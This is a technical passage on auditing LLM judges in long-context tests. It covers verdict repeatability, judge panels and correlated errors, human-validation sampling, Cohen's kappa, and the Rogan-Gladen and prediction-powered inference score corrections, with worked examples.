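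A judge's verdict can also depend on how many rules it checks at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had judges decide whether an AI's response broke a rule, first checking that rule alone and then as part of a larger set. One response said that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked the rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the larger set. In nearly all such inconsistencies, the judge was more lenient with the larger set, and they became more common as the set grew. Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did.

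The rules in that study concern an AI's behavior, but a list of criteria for a factual answer could have the same effect. A judge that checks fifteen criteria in one call may pass answers that it would fail if it checked each criterion separately.

Grading answers in batches can also change verdicts, as Xie and Alanwar's experiment showed, so a tester who does this should also grade a sample of them one per call. If the single verdicts are consistently stricter or more lenient than the batch verdicts, batching affects the overall score as well as individual answers.

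### Different verdicts on the same answer

Huang and colleagues measured repeatability on 595 answers from LoCoMo, LongMemEval and a test with contradictory facts. About half had been marked correct. They sent every answer back to the original judge, GPT-4o-mini, and then to three other OpenAI models.

| Judge | Agreement with the original verdicts (%) | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini again | 95.8 | 0.89 |
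| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 91.0 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5-nano | 83.6 | 0.67 |

The agreement and κ in the first row are slightly inconsistent. Half the original verdicts were positive, so 95.8% agreement gives a κ of about 0.92, while a κ of 0.89 would mean about 94.5% agreement. Either way, around one verdict in twenty changed, even though the judge ran at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model choose its most probable output every time.

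Random changes in the judge's verdicts hardly affect the average score on a large test. If 4% of 5,000 verdicts change at random, half in each direction on average, the score typically moves by about 0.3 points. On a test with 100 answers, the same rate of change typically moves the score by about 2 points, enough to swap the ranking of two models with close scores. Grading each answer three times and taking the majority verdict reduces this noise, as does adding questions.

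Agreement among the four judges also depended on the test, with a κ of 0.89 on LongMemEval, 0.76 on the contradictory facts and 0.68 on LoCoMo. In Li's comparison, Gemini and Claude likewise agreed more on LongMemEval (κ of 0.89 to 0.97) than on LoCoMo (0.74 to 0.84). Li suggests this is because LongMemEval's answers are more often exact phrases from the conversation. The errors and vague entries in LoCoMo's answer key probably contribute too. When judges disagree often, rewriting the questions and the key may therefore help more than looking for a better judge.

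A judge can also repeat the same mistake every time, which a plain rerun can't reveal. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, look for such mistakes without human labels. They examine three signs that a panel's verdict on one item may be wrong:

- the panel as a whole is undecided;
- individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' verdicts predict;
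- the verdict changes when the answers swap places or the instructions become stricter.

They convert each sign into a percentile between 0 and 1, written u, c and s, and combine them into a risk score:

risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

In one example, four of five judges agreed on the wrong answer. The percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which gives a risk of 0.955, so the item would go to a person despite the majority.

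Across five datasets, the majority verdict was wrong on 19% to 37% of items, or 27% on average. In the half of items with the lowest risk scores, the average error rate was 14.7%. A much simpler method, which uses only how close the panel's average probability is to 50%, reached 17.4%. The simpler method is probably enough for most testers.

These error rates overstate how often a judge errs when it grades with an answer key. Most of the tasks were choices between two options, and in one dataset the verdict counted as correct was a human preference, on which people often disagree. The same method can still be used with a key. A tester can grade a sample with two equivalent wordings of the prompt and have a person read the answers whose verdict changes.

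### Why a panel can't remove a shared error

Panels of LLM judges became popular after Verga and colleagues proposed them in 2024. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) recounts that their panel of smaller models from different families agreed with people better than one large judge did, at about a seventh of the cost. Panels also make rankings less dependent on any one judge. In *Magis-Bench*, leaving out any one of the four judges changed no model's rank by more than two places.

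A panel can only cancel mistakes that its members don't share. Suppose all the judges get the same 5% of answers wrong, perhaps because the answer key is vague there, and each also makes random mistakes on 5% of the rest. A single judge is then wrong on 9.8% of answers and a majority of three on 5.7%. Adding more judges can't bring the error rate below 5%. Running one judge many times also has a minimum error rate, which is higher in practice because every run shares all of that judge's lasting biases.

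Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Nine leading models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had also labeled. Together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges. A standard formula for the value of n correlated votes shows what this implies:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

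Here r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine judges are worth two independent votes if r is about 0.44, and at that correlation a hundred would be worth about 2.3. Kohli's judges had no answer key. A good key should remove many of the shared mistakes, but any errors in the key would add new ones.

Majority voting works especially badly when every judge is too lenient. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research center at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of open-ended outputs. The models recognized over 96% of the valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. If 14 judges each caught a quarter of the invalid outputs independently, a majority would catch only about 1% of them. Rejecting an output when at least four judges object would catch 48% of the invalid outputs and wrongly reject only about 0.2% of the valid ones.

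AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that this four-vote veto cut the largest error in the estimated scores from 17.6% for single judges to 2.8%, while majority voting cut it only to 14.8%. A correction based on human labels cut it to 1.2%, but the labels took about 200 hours of work. The veto works because it offsets the judges' known leniency. It would increase the error if the judges were already too strict, so a tester needs some human grades before choosing it.

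Human grades also help to decide which judges to include in a panel. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small labeled sample to find judges the tester can drop because they only repeat the others' verdicts, and judges that help only on certain kinds of questions. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) argues that the number of human labels should limit the size of a panel. Three judges with yes-or-no verdicts can produce 8 combinations, but nine can produce 512, and a tester with 300 labeled answers can't estimate what each one means.

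For most long-context tests, two or three judges from different model families are enough. The rest of the budget is usually better spent on human grades than on a fourth judge.

### Running the tests on one sample

Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026) describes Google's three-part guidance for auditing a judge. The first part is to grade the same outputs several times and measure how much the scores vary. The second is to compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The third is to use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by having different models grade the same output. Google suggests that consensus between models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. This works if one judge changes and the others don't, but it misses errors that the judges share.

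A tester can run most of these checks on one random sample of about 300 answers, which should include some from every tested model. After the normal grading, each further run changes one thing.

| Further run | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The same prompt and judge again | Share of changed verdicts |
| A judge from another family | Change in score, separately for each tested model |
| Key and answer in reverse order | Share of changed verdicts |
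| One answer or criterion per call, if the test uses batches | Share of changed verdicts, and whether most go in one direction |
| Longer versions of 100 of the answers | Changes among correct and wrong answers separately |

The plain rerun is the baseline for the other tests. If 4% of verdicts change in the plain rerun and 5% change when the answer key is moved within the prompt, prompt order probably has little effect. With 300 answers, a rate of 4% has a margin of error of about two points, so the sample will reveal large problems but can miss small ones. It is too small to measure a self-preference of a few points.

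These checks are designed for models that are trying to answer the question, so anyone who grades outside submissions for a public ranking should also look for text written to manipulate the judge.

The tester should repeat the audit whenever the judge, the prompt or the kind of question changes. A company may also update a model without changing its name, so it helps to keep the sample and its verdicts and regrade the sample before each new round of results.

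## Checking the judge against human graders

People have to grade some of the same answers as the judge to find out whether its verdicts are right. Comparing the two sets of grades gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Rerunning the judge or adding a second one can show that a verdict is unstable, but not whether it is right.

### How often researchers do this

Many researchers don't check their LLM judge against human graders, but the share who do is higher than one published figure suggests. Vaugrante and Hagendorff write that fewer than 8% of studies with an LLM judge explicitly validate it against human judgment. They cite *Order in the Evaluation Court* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers. Yang and colleagues found only 254 papers that compared a judge with people, but they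 divided that number by all papers on common text-generation tasks, most of which didn't use a judge.

| Papers | Number | Share that compare the judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| All papers on the 30 most common generation tasks | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| Papers that use an LLM judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| Papers that use both an LLM judge and human graders | 433 | 58.7% |

More than six in ten papers with a judge report no comparison. In 179 of them, the researchers had both human and judge grades but didn't compare them, although some may have used people and the judge for different purposes. The count of 254 is uncertain because a single language model classified each paper as making a comparison or not. Yang and colleagues had people check the extraction on 110 papers, but not for that question.

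### Drawing and grading the sample

A sound audit has six steps:

1. Take the sample from the final run, after fixing the answer key and the judge's instructions. Changing either one can change the error rates.
2. Sort all answers by question type, then by tested model, then by length of text. Take every 50th or 100th answer from a random starting point. This spreads the sample evenly without separate quotas, which would quickly become unmanageable. Four question types, four models and ten lengths already make 160 combinations.
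3. Hide the judge's verdict, the name of the tested model and the length of the text. Give the graders the question, the entry in the key, the supporting passage and the same grading rule that the judge received.
4. Have two people grade every answer independently. They can practice together on about twenty other answers first.
5. Record how often the two agree. Then have a third person settle the disagreements, going back to the full text where necessary.
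6. Compare the judge with the settled grades and count all four outcomes: both correct, false acceptance, false rejection and both wrong. Keep separate counts for each tested model and question type.

The sample should also cover as many different questions as possible. A long-context test often puts the same question to several models at several lengths. If the answer key is too narrow for that question, the judge may reject the same good answer every time, so the tester learns less from ten answers to one question than from one answer to each of ten questions. The formula for the number of effective votes in a panel of judges also applies here. If the judge's errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, then 300 answers to 30 questions give about as much information as 107 independent ones.

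### Oversampling borderline answers

Most answers are easy to grade, so a random sample contains few of the judge's mistakes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the judge designs disagreed most on 47 of the 600 answers, and those 47 accounted for about four fifths of all judge errors. A random sample of 100 would include about eight of them.

If an answer's verdict changes when a second judge grades it or when the prompt is reworded, the answer is probably a borderline case. The tester can have people grade a larger share of these answers than of the rest.

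Suppose a test has 5,000 answers and a second judge flags 250 of them. People grade 100 of the flagged answers and 200 of the other 4,750. Each graded answer has to count for the number of answers it represents, which is 250 / 100 = 2.5 for a flagged answer and 4,750 / 200 = 23.75 for an unflagged one. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | Flagged, graded | Not flagged, graded | Reweighted to 5,000 |
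|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 30 | 130 | 3,162.5 |
| False acceptance | 25 | 3 | 133.75 |
| False rejection | 15 | 1 | 61.25 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 66 | 1,642.5 |

Oversampling difficult cases without reweighting the results makes a judge look less accurate than it is. Without the weights, the judge appears to be wrong on 44 of 300 answers, or 14.7%. With them, its error rate is 195 / 5,000, or 3.9%. Weighting also raises its estimated sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.98 and its estimated specificity from 0.77 to 0.92.

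The main benefit of oversampling flagged answers is that people can read 44 mistakes instead of about 12, which makes it much easier to see what the judge gets wrong. Oversampling doesn't always make the estimate of the overall error rate much more precise. Here it reduces the margin of error only from 2.2 points, for a plain random sample of 300, to 1.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the answers that weren't flagged.

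### 59 out of 60

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili checked the judge on their Balzac quizzes by having one person grade 60 of the 26,160 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of these answers, 20 were about stated facts, 20 required a conclusion and 20 were about absent facts. The person and the judge disagreed on one answer, an agreement rate of 98.3%, and the researchers call the judge a highly reliable proxy for human evaluation.

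Sixty answers are too few to establish that, though it may be true. The judge matched the person on 59 of them, which gives an exact 95% interval from 91.1% to just under 100%. Over the whole experiment, the number of verdicts a person would dispute could be anywhere from about ten to 2,300. The estimates for each category are even less certain because each rests on only 20 answers. If the judge matched the person on all 20, the true rate could be as low as 83%, and if it matched on 19, as low as 75%.

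The sample also contained few wrong answers. In the main experiment the judge marked about 88% of answers correct, so a sample of 60 would typically include about seven wrong ones. Even if the judge marked all seven wrong, its true specificity could be as low as 59%. Some of the 60 were also very easy to grade, because the prompt against guessing called for a fixed phrase when the fact was absent.

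### A strict judge and a lenient one

Two other audits include enough detail to show which way the judge erred. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom et al., 2026) tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations, and GPT-4o graded the answers against official replies from the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers then graded GPT-4o's answers by hand, which GPT-4o had also graded as the judge.

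In *REMem*, Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM judge with human graders on 100 randomly chosen LoCoMo answers. The judge accepted 74 answers and people accepted 71. They agreed on 93 answers, accepting 69 and rejecting 24. The judge accepted five that people marked wrong and rejected two that people marked correct.

| | Fire-safety questions (%) | LoCoMo answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
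| Both correct | 61.2 | 69 |
| False acceptance | 0.9 | 5 |
| False rejection | 10.8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 27.1 | 24 |
| Agreement | 88.3 | 93 |
| Score according to people | 72.0 | 71 |
| Score according to the judge | 62.1 | 74 |

For the fire-safety judge, sensitivity is 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85 and specificity is 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.97. For the LoCoMo judge, sensitivity is 69 / 71 = 0.97 and specificity is 24 / 29 = 0.83. The first judge is stricter than the human graders and the second is more lenient, a difference that can't be seen from their agreement rates of 88.3% and 93%. If both judges kept these error rates and graded the same answers, 72% of them correct, the first would give a score of 62% and the second 75%.

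The evidence for strictness is stronger for the first judge than for the LoCoMo judge. The first judge made twelve times as many false rejections as false acceptances, which would be unlikely to happen by chance even if the audit covered only 100 answers. Chae and colleagues give percentages without the number of answers, so their margin of error is unknown. The LoCoMo judge's seven errors split five to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur 45% of the time if both kinds of error were equally likely. Its specificity, estimated from 29 wrong answers, could be anywhere from 64% to 94%.

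Another reason to believe the LoCoMo judge is lenient is that Shu and colleagues used Mem0's generous grading prompt. The wrong answers the judge accepted were incomplete lists and mistakes about time. The two correct answers it rejected were paraphrases.

Chae and colleagues trace most of their judge's false rejections to short official replies. The judge, GPT-4o, tended to mark an answer wrong when it gave more specific details than the official reply. The human graders could confirm these details in the relevant legal documents, but the judge had only the official reply. Some of its apparent strictness may therefore come from an incomplete answer key, in which case the fix is to add detail to the key rather than make the prompt more lenient.

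### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for chance agreement like Scott's π, but it uses each grader's own rate of marking answers correct instead of the average of the two. Let P be the share of answers on which the judge and people agree, h the share that people mark correct and j the share that the judge marks correct. The agreement expected by chance is

C = h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j)

and

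κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

For the fire-safety judge, C = 0.72 × 0.621 + 0.28 × 0.379 = 0.553, so κ = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74. For the LoCoMo judge, C is 0.601 and κ is 0.82.

One problem with κ is that it depends on the share of answers that are correct. The table shows this for the hypothetical judge introduced at the start, which has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%.

| Truly correct answers | Agreement | κ |
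|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 91% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 93% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 94.5% | 0.74 |
| 98% | 95% | 0.40 |

The judge is equally good in every row. When nearly all the answers are correct, however, chance agreement is above 90%, and a few errors remove most of the possible improvement over chance. A low κ on a very easy or very hard test therefore doesn't prove that the judge is bad. A high agreement rate doesn't prove that the judge is good either, because on a test where 98% of the answers are correct, a program that accepts every answer agrees with human graders 98% of the time and has a κ of 0.

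Like the agreement rate, kappa doesn't show whether the judge accepted wrong answers or rejected correct ones. The LoCoMo judge accepted 5 of the 29 wrong answers, even though its kappa is above 0.8, a level researchers often describe as "almost perfect". The four counts are more useful than either statistic, because readers can use them to calculate both statistics and the rate of each kind of error.

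### When people disagree with each other

When two people grade an answer differently, a judge can match at most one of them. If they give the same grade to 95% of the answers, the judge's average agreement with the two can't exceed 97.5%. Agreement between people is therefore a useful benchmark for a judge.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the judge agreed with one human grader on 90.2% of 235 answers and with a second on 86.0%, while the two humans agreed with each other on 95.7%. The judge therefore disagreed with the first grader on 23 answers and with the second on 33, and the humans disagreed with each other on 10. For these counts to be consistent, the judge must have agreed with the first grader on all 10 disputed answers and contradicted both humans on 23 of the 225 answers on which they agreed.

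So disputes between people explain none of the judge's 23 disagreements with the first grader. When the human graders agreed, the judge contradicted them about one time in ten. The result was similar in a second set of 235 answers, graded on whether models complied with harmful requests, where the judge contradicted both people on 17 of the 231 answers they agreed on. In both sets, the judge did clearly worse than a second human grader would have.

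The researchers stratified these samples by evaluation outcome, among other factors, and reported raw percentages. The rates may therefore differ in the full experiment, where most answers were correct.

Chae and colleagues found the same kind of gap. Their two human graders had a κ of 0.88 with each other, compared with 0.74 for the judge. At that share of correct answers, a κ of 0.88 corresponds to about 95% agreement, roughly seven percentage points more than the judge's.

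A model can match settled human labels more often than two people match each other. In the human check by Yang and colleagues, 11 researchers shared the 110 papers, two of them labeled each paper independently, and a third settled conflicts. The two readers agreed on whether a paper used an LLM judge for only 89.1% of the papers, while the language models' combined answer matched the settled label for 95.5%. This can happen because people make different mistakes. If two people are each right 94% of the time and err independently, they agree on only about 89% of the answers, and a careful third reader can settle most of the disagreements correctly.

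Low agreement between people can also mean that the question or the grading rule is vague. In another part of their study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate how toxic and how positive sentences were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The raters agreed less about toxicity, and the judges' ratings were also further from the human average on toxicity (0.61 points) than on positivity (0.37 points). If two careful graders agree on only 85% of the answers to a factual test, the tester should rewrite the rule before blaming the judge.

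### Whether people should be the standard

In a test of facts, an answer is correct if the document supports it, and human grades are only evidence of whether it does. Human graders get tired and can miss a sentence in a document of 100,000 tokens. If they use the same answer key as the judge, they will also repeat the key's errors. Giving them the supporting passages and access to the rest of the document prevents many of these mistakes.

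People still make the final decision about what counts as a good enough answer, because the text doesn't determine it. But the tester should make that decision once, in the grading rule, rather than leave it to each grader.

Some disagreements between the judge and human graders will turn out to be human mistakes, but rechecking only those disagreements can only raise the agreement rate. In the LoCoMo audit, for example, if a recheck of the seven disagreements overturned three of the human grades, agreement would rise from 93% to 96%. The recheck would miss any mistakes that the judge and the human graders shared on the other 93 answers. The person who rechecks should therefore also get a random sample of the answers on which they agreed, without knowing which are which, and the tester should also publish the agreement rate from before the recheck.

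Yang and colleagues go further and argue that judges and people measure different dimensions of quality, so neither can replace the other. Part of their evidence is that papers with an LLM judge tend to use different automatic metrics from papers with human graders. That reflects how researchers design their studies and is weak evidence that the grades differ. Their better evidence comes from papers that compared judge and human grades, where the average correlation ranged from about 0.35 for fluency to 0.47–0.71 for overall quality, depending on the statistic. But people often disagree with each other about fluency and quality too. The audits in this section found far closer agreement between judges and people on the much narrower question of whether an answer matches a reference.

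### How many answers to grade

For a simple random sample, the number of answers needed is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the rate the tester expects to find and d is the acceptable margin of error. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval.

| Expected rate | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73 | 203 | 457 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 865 |
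| 80% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |

The size of the whole test hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. The formula understates the uncertainty when the expected rate is very close to 100% or the sample is small, and an exact interval is better in those cases.

For overall agreement, n is the number of answers in the sample. For sensitivity, it is the number of truly correct answers, and for specificity, the number of truly wrong ones. Measuring specificity on an easy test therefore takes a large sample. If 90% of the answers are correct and the judge's specificity is about 90%, a margin of 5 points requires 139 wrong answers, which means a random sample of about 1,400 answers.

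To measure the judge's false acceptances, the tester can draw extra answers that the judge accepted but a second judge rejected, and then reweight the sample. Drawing extra answers that the first judge rejected doesn't help, because none of them are false acceptances. The tester can also write wrong answers deliberately, as Penfield Labs did for LoCoMo. This shows which kinds of mistakes the judge misses, but not how often the tested models make them.

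Comparing models takes even more grading. If 300 audited answers come from six models, each model has only 50, and an agreement rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points. That is enough to detect that the judge treats one model very differently from the others, but not to detect a difference of a few points. If two people each graded 400 answers at two minutes per answer, each would need about 13 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements.

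## Correcting and reporting the score

Once people have graded a sample of the answers, a tester can use a short calculation to estimate the score human graders would have given the whole test. The estimate can be far off if the graded answers come from a different model than the one being tested.

### How the judge's errors change a score

Let a be the true accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, and let Se and Sp be the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge accepts a share Se of the correct answers and a share 1 − Sp of the wrong ones. The expected judged score p is therefore

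p = a × Se + (1 − a) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose Se is 0.9 and Sp is 0.7. A model with a true score of 0.50 gets 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and a model with a true score of 0.90 gets 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24. Rearranging the formula shows why:

p = (1 − Sp) + a × (Se + Sp − 1)

The factor Se + Sp − 1, which also helped choose between grading instructions, is called Youden's J. It is 0.6 for this judge, and 40 × 0.6 = 24. A perfect judge has a J of 1. If J is 0, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so all models get the same expected score.

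The two kinds of error cancel out when the true accuracy is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). The judged score is too high below that point and too low above it. For this judge, the point is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. For the strict judge in Chae and colleagues' fire-safety test, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.968, it is only 0.18, so almost any useful model would get too low a score.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

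Solving the formula for a gives

a = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges. The fire-safety judge gave a score of 0.621, so the corrected score is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589 / 0.818 = 0.72.

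That matches the human score because the error rates come from the same answers. The correction is useful for answers that people haven't graded. If the same judge gave another set of answers 70%, with the same error rates, the corrected score would be 82%.

That condition is often hard to check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. In a labeled sample, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. But the sample contained no pairs of comments from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs, an assumption they call plausible but untested.

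### A confidence interval with three sources of uncertainty

Suppose a test has 5,000 answers and people grade a random 300 of them. Let n be the number of answers that only the judge grades, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the human-labeled sample. In simplified form, the 95% interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* is

a ± (1.96 / J) × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + a² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ]

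Each term under the root is one source of uncertainty:

- **The test answers.** Another set of questions would have given a somewhat different judged score.
- **The labeled wrong answers.** They give only an estimate of the specificity.
- **The labeled correct answers.** They give only an estimate of the sensitivity.

Dividing by J magnifies all three. The full version also makes small adjustments for small samples. It adds one accepted and one rejected answer to each labeled group, adds about two of each to the test answers, and then moves the center of the interval by

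2 × 1.96² × [ a × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − a) × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ]

If the judge in this example has the fire-safety judge's error rates and 216 of the 300 labeled answers are correct, the interval runs from about 67% to 77%. Over three quarters of the variance comes from the labeled answers that are correct and about an eighth from the test answers, so judging more test answers would hardly narrow the interval. Ignoring the judge's errors would give a much narrower interval, 60.7% to 63.5%, but its upper end would be 8.5 points below the true score.

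In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, the corrected interval contained the true score about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except where the judge's errors cancelled out.

In one example, the paper also reports that about 200 labeled answers bring the width of the interval below 0.1, given a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, a judged score of 0.3 and an unlimited number of test answers. This seems too optimistic. The paper's own formula gives a width of 0.13 for 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, so the 200 may mean 200 of each kind. The example is also unusually favorable, because the corrected score is exactly 0 and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. For a judged score of 0.6, a tester using the same judge would need about 640 labels.

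Labeling more answers of the kind that contributes most to the uncertainty can narrow the interval. The paper recommends a ratio of wrong to correct answers of about

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[ (1 − Sp) / (1 − Se) ]

For the fire-safety judge, this ratio is 0.28, or about 66 wrong and 234 correct answers out of 300. In practice, nobody knows whether an answer is correct until a person has graded it, so a plain random sample is usually simpler.

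### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's score on the unlabeled answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the labeled ones. In the example, false acceptances add 0.9 points to the judged score and false rejections remove 10.8, so the average error is −9.9 points. Subtracting this error from the judged score of 62.1% gives a corrected score of 72.0%.

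A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much weight to give the judge:

corrected score = h + λ × (p − q)

Here h is the human score on the labeled sample, q is the judge's score on the same sample, and p is the judge's score on the other answers. The result is the human score when λ is 0 and plain PPI when λ is 1. The best λ is about 0.66 in this example, and it approaches 0 as the judge gets worse. The table compares the methods on the same 5,000 answers, in percentage points.

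| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 4,700 answers | 62.1 | ±1.4 |
| People alone, 300 answers | 72.0 | ±5.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 72.0 | ±4.8 |
| PPI | 72.0 | ±4.0 |
| PPI++ | 72.0 | ±3.5 |

With PPI++, the 300 human labels are about as informative as 650 without a judge. The Rogan-Gladen correction barely improves on using the human labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the share of labeled answers that are correct.

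With a weaker judge, correcting the score can be worse than using human grades alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to beat human grading with the same number of labels. At 90%, the correction beats human grading only when the true score is between about 17% and 83%. The paper tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and none was good enough.

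*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples whenever the labeled sample is drawn at random from the test and the judge is imperfect but better than chance. In the paper's comparison on Chatbot Arena votes, with 10% of the votes as labels, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. But the samples had fewer than 50 labels and J was only 0.14 to 0.46, so the difference should be much smaller for a good judge with an answer key.

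The gain over human labels alone can be modest. In a case study from *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the judge was off by about 13 points. Methods based on PPI corrected this error and gave intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone.

PPI also works directly with partial credit or penalties for wrong answers, since it needs only the judge's average error in points. The Rogan-Gladen formula needs yes-or-no verdicts. A version for more categories exists, but even with three labels (correct, incorrect and not attempted), it requires estimates of six error rates.

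### When the labeled answers come from somewhere else

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* still prefers Rogan-Gladen because PPI becomes biased when the labeled answers and the test answers differ in accuracy. For example, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 scores a model with a true score of 90% at 84%, which is 6 points too low. It scores a model with a true score of 50% at 60%, which is 10 points too high. If the tester uses labeled answers from the first model to correct the second model's score, PPI adds 6 points and raises it to 66%, while Rogan-Gladen correctly lowers it to 50%.

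This advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive what happens when it doesn't. If Se′ and Sp′ are the judge's rates for the new model, the corrected score is off by

[ a × (Se′ − Se) + (1 − a) × (Sp − Sp′) ] / J

If the 50% model's wrong answers are vaguer than the labeled model's, the judge's specificity for it might be 0.5 instead of 0.7. The error would then be 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.17, and the corrected score would be 67%. Such a difference is realistic, since the LoCoMo judge that Penfield Labs tested accepted vague wrong answers far more often than specific errors.

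Ameur and colleagues simulated a comparison of four AI agents in which the judge's error rates differed from agent to agent. Even when the labeled sample gave the exact average error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. When they instead labeled a random sample of each agent's outputs and used a method related to PPI, the average error stayed below 0.3 points for every agent.

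Both sides of the dispute are therefore right about the case they studied. If people grade a random sample of each model's answers, as a careful tester should arrange, PPI++ is the better choice. If people have graded only another model's answers, Rogan-Gladen can work, but only if the judge has the same error rates on both models' answers. Checking this requires human grades for some of the new model's answers.

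### A comparison that came out backwards

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared labels can badly distort a comparison. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the 717 biology questions in MMLU-Pro. A third of the questions supplied the labels, and the rest served as the test. On the test questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and Qwen's was 71.8%. Both judges were worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

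| Judge | Tested model | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 0.746 | 0.348 | 0.094 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 0.988 | 0.395 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 | 0.746 | 0.435 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 | 0.975 | 0.553 | 0.528 |

Fiedler then estimated Gemma's lead over Qwen in several ways. The true lead was 4.8 points. The table gives each estimate in points, with its 95% interval in brackets.

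| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 [−17.3, −7.9] | −11.5 [−16.5, −6.3] |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 [−49.3, −19.4] | −21.8 [−34.1, −11.7] |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 [−63.5, 52.8] | −6.6 [−64.1, 34.6] |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | 14.9 [5.9, 23.7] | 13.7 [4.2, 22.4] |

With shared labels, the correction made the raw score much less accurate, and the true accuracy was well outside the resulting interval. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 69.9% of Gemma's answers. Using Qwen's error rates, the formula gives (0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / 0.383, or about 25%, for a model that was right more than three quarters of the time. The correction attributed Gemma's low judged score to wrong answers, but the judge had rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers.

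The PPI++ estimates had the right sign but overstated the lead by about nine or ten points. The estimates for both judges used the same split of the questions into labeled and test sets, so both errors may come from one unlucky draw rather than being independent. With judges this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels and can do little to correct an unrepresentative sample.

The judges' task was also unusually hard. They saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, had no answer key, and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A judge that compares a short answer with a key should have a much higher J. But even at a J of 0.85, if the judge's sensitivity for a model with 80% accuracy is five points lower than the estimate from the labels, the corrected score is 4.7 points too low, which is more than many published leads.

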